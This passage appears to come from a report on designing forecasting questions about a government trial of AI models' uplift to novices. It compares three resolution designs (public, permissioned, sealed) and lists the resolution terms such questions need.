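| When forecasters get scores | June 2028 | March 2028 | On declassification, or never |
| What the public learns | Whatever the Testing Office publishes | One of three answers | Nothing until the seal opens |
| Most likely failure | A NO that hides a positive finding | An official blocks the answer after seeing it | Nobody opens the seal |

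Organisers who can get permission in advance should prefer version (b), because it gives forecasters a correct and timely score. If officials refuse, running (a) and (c) together would be better than running either alone. Version (a) would give a public answer in 2028. Years later, the opened seals would show how often the Testing Office had published its positive and negative findings, rates that readers need to interpret its silence. A dozen opened seals would give only rough estimates of these rates, but no estimates exist now.

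### A checklist of resolution terms

Before the question opens, its published terms should cover the following points.

- Which body must run the trial, and whether trials by contractors, allied governments or AI companies count.
- Which date matters: the end of the trial, the signing of the report or the publication of a statement.
- Which models are on the list, whether their safeguards are on, and what happens if a developer renames or withdraws one.
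- Who counts as a novice, and what the comparison group may use. A group that may use a search engine needs a rule about AI answers at the top of the results.
- Which stage of the work the tasks cover, described broadly enough not to help an attacker.
- The size of the effect, the required statistical confidence, and the success rate in the comparison group above which the trial is unusable.
- A dated copy of every outside definition and starting value, with a rule for what happens if an organisation rewrites its framework. The 2025 survey needed this rule within five months of opening.
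- Which documents count as evidence, and which one prevails if they disagree.
- Who decides the answer, who takes over if that office closes, and who may not forecast.
- Written permission to publish every possible answer, signed before the trial begins.
- How the organisers will record a negative finding, an unusable trial and plain silence. In version (b) the published answer has to be the same CANNOT SAY for every kind of unusable trial, with the reason in the classified file.
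- For a sealed answer, the exact text format, the hash function, the two places where officials keep the random value, and the date after which the question is void.
- How long the organisers will accept corrections, and whether a later trial with a different result can change the answer. It should not, because the question is about what the 2027 trial found.
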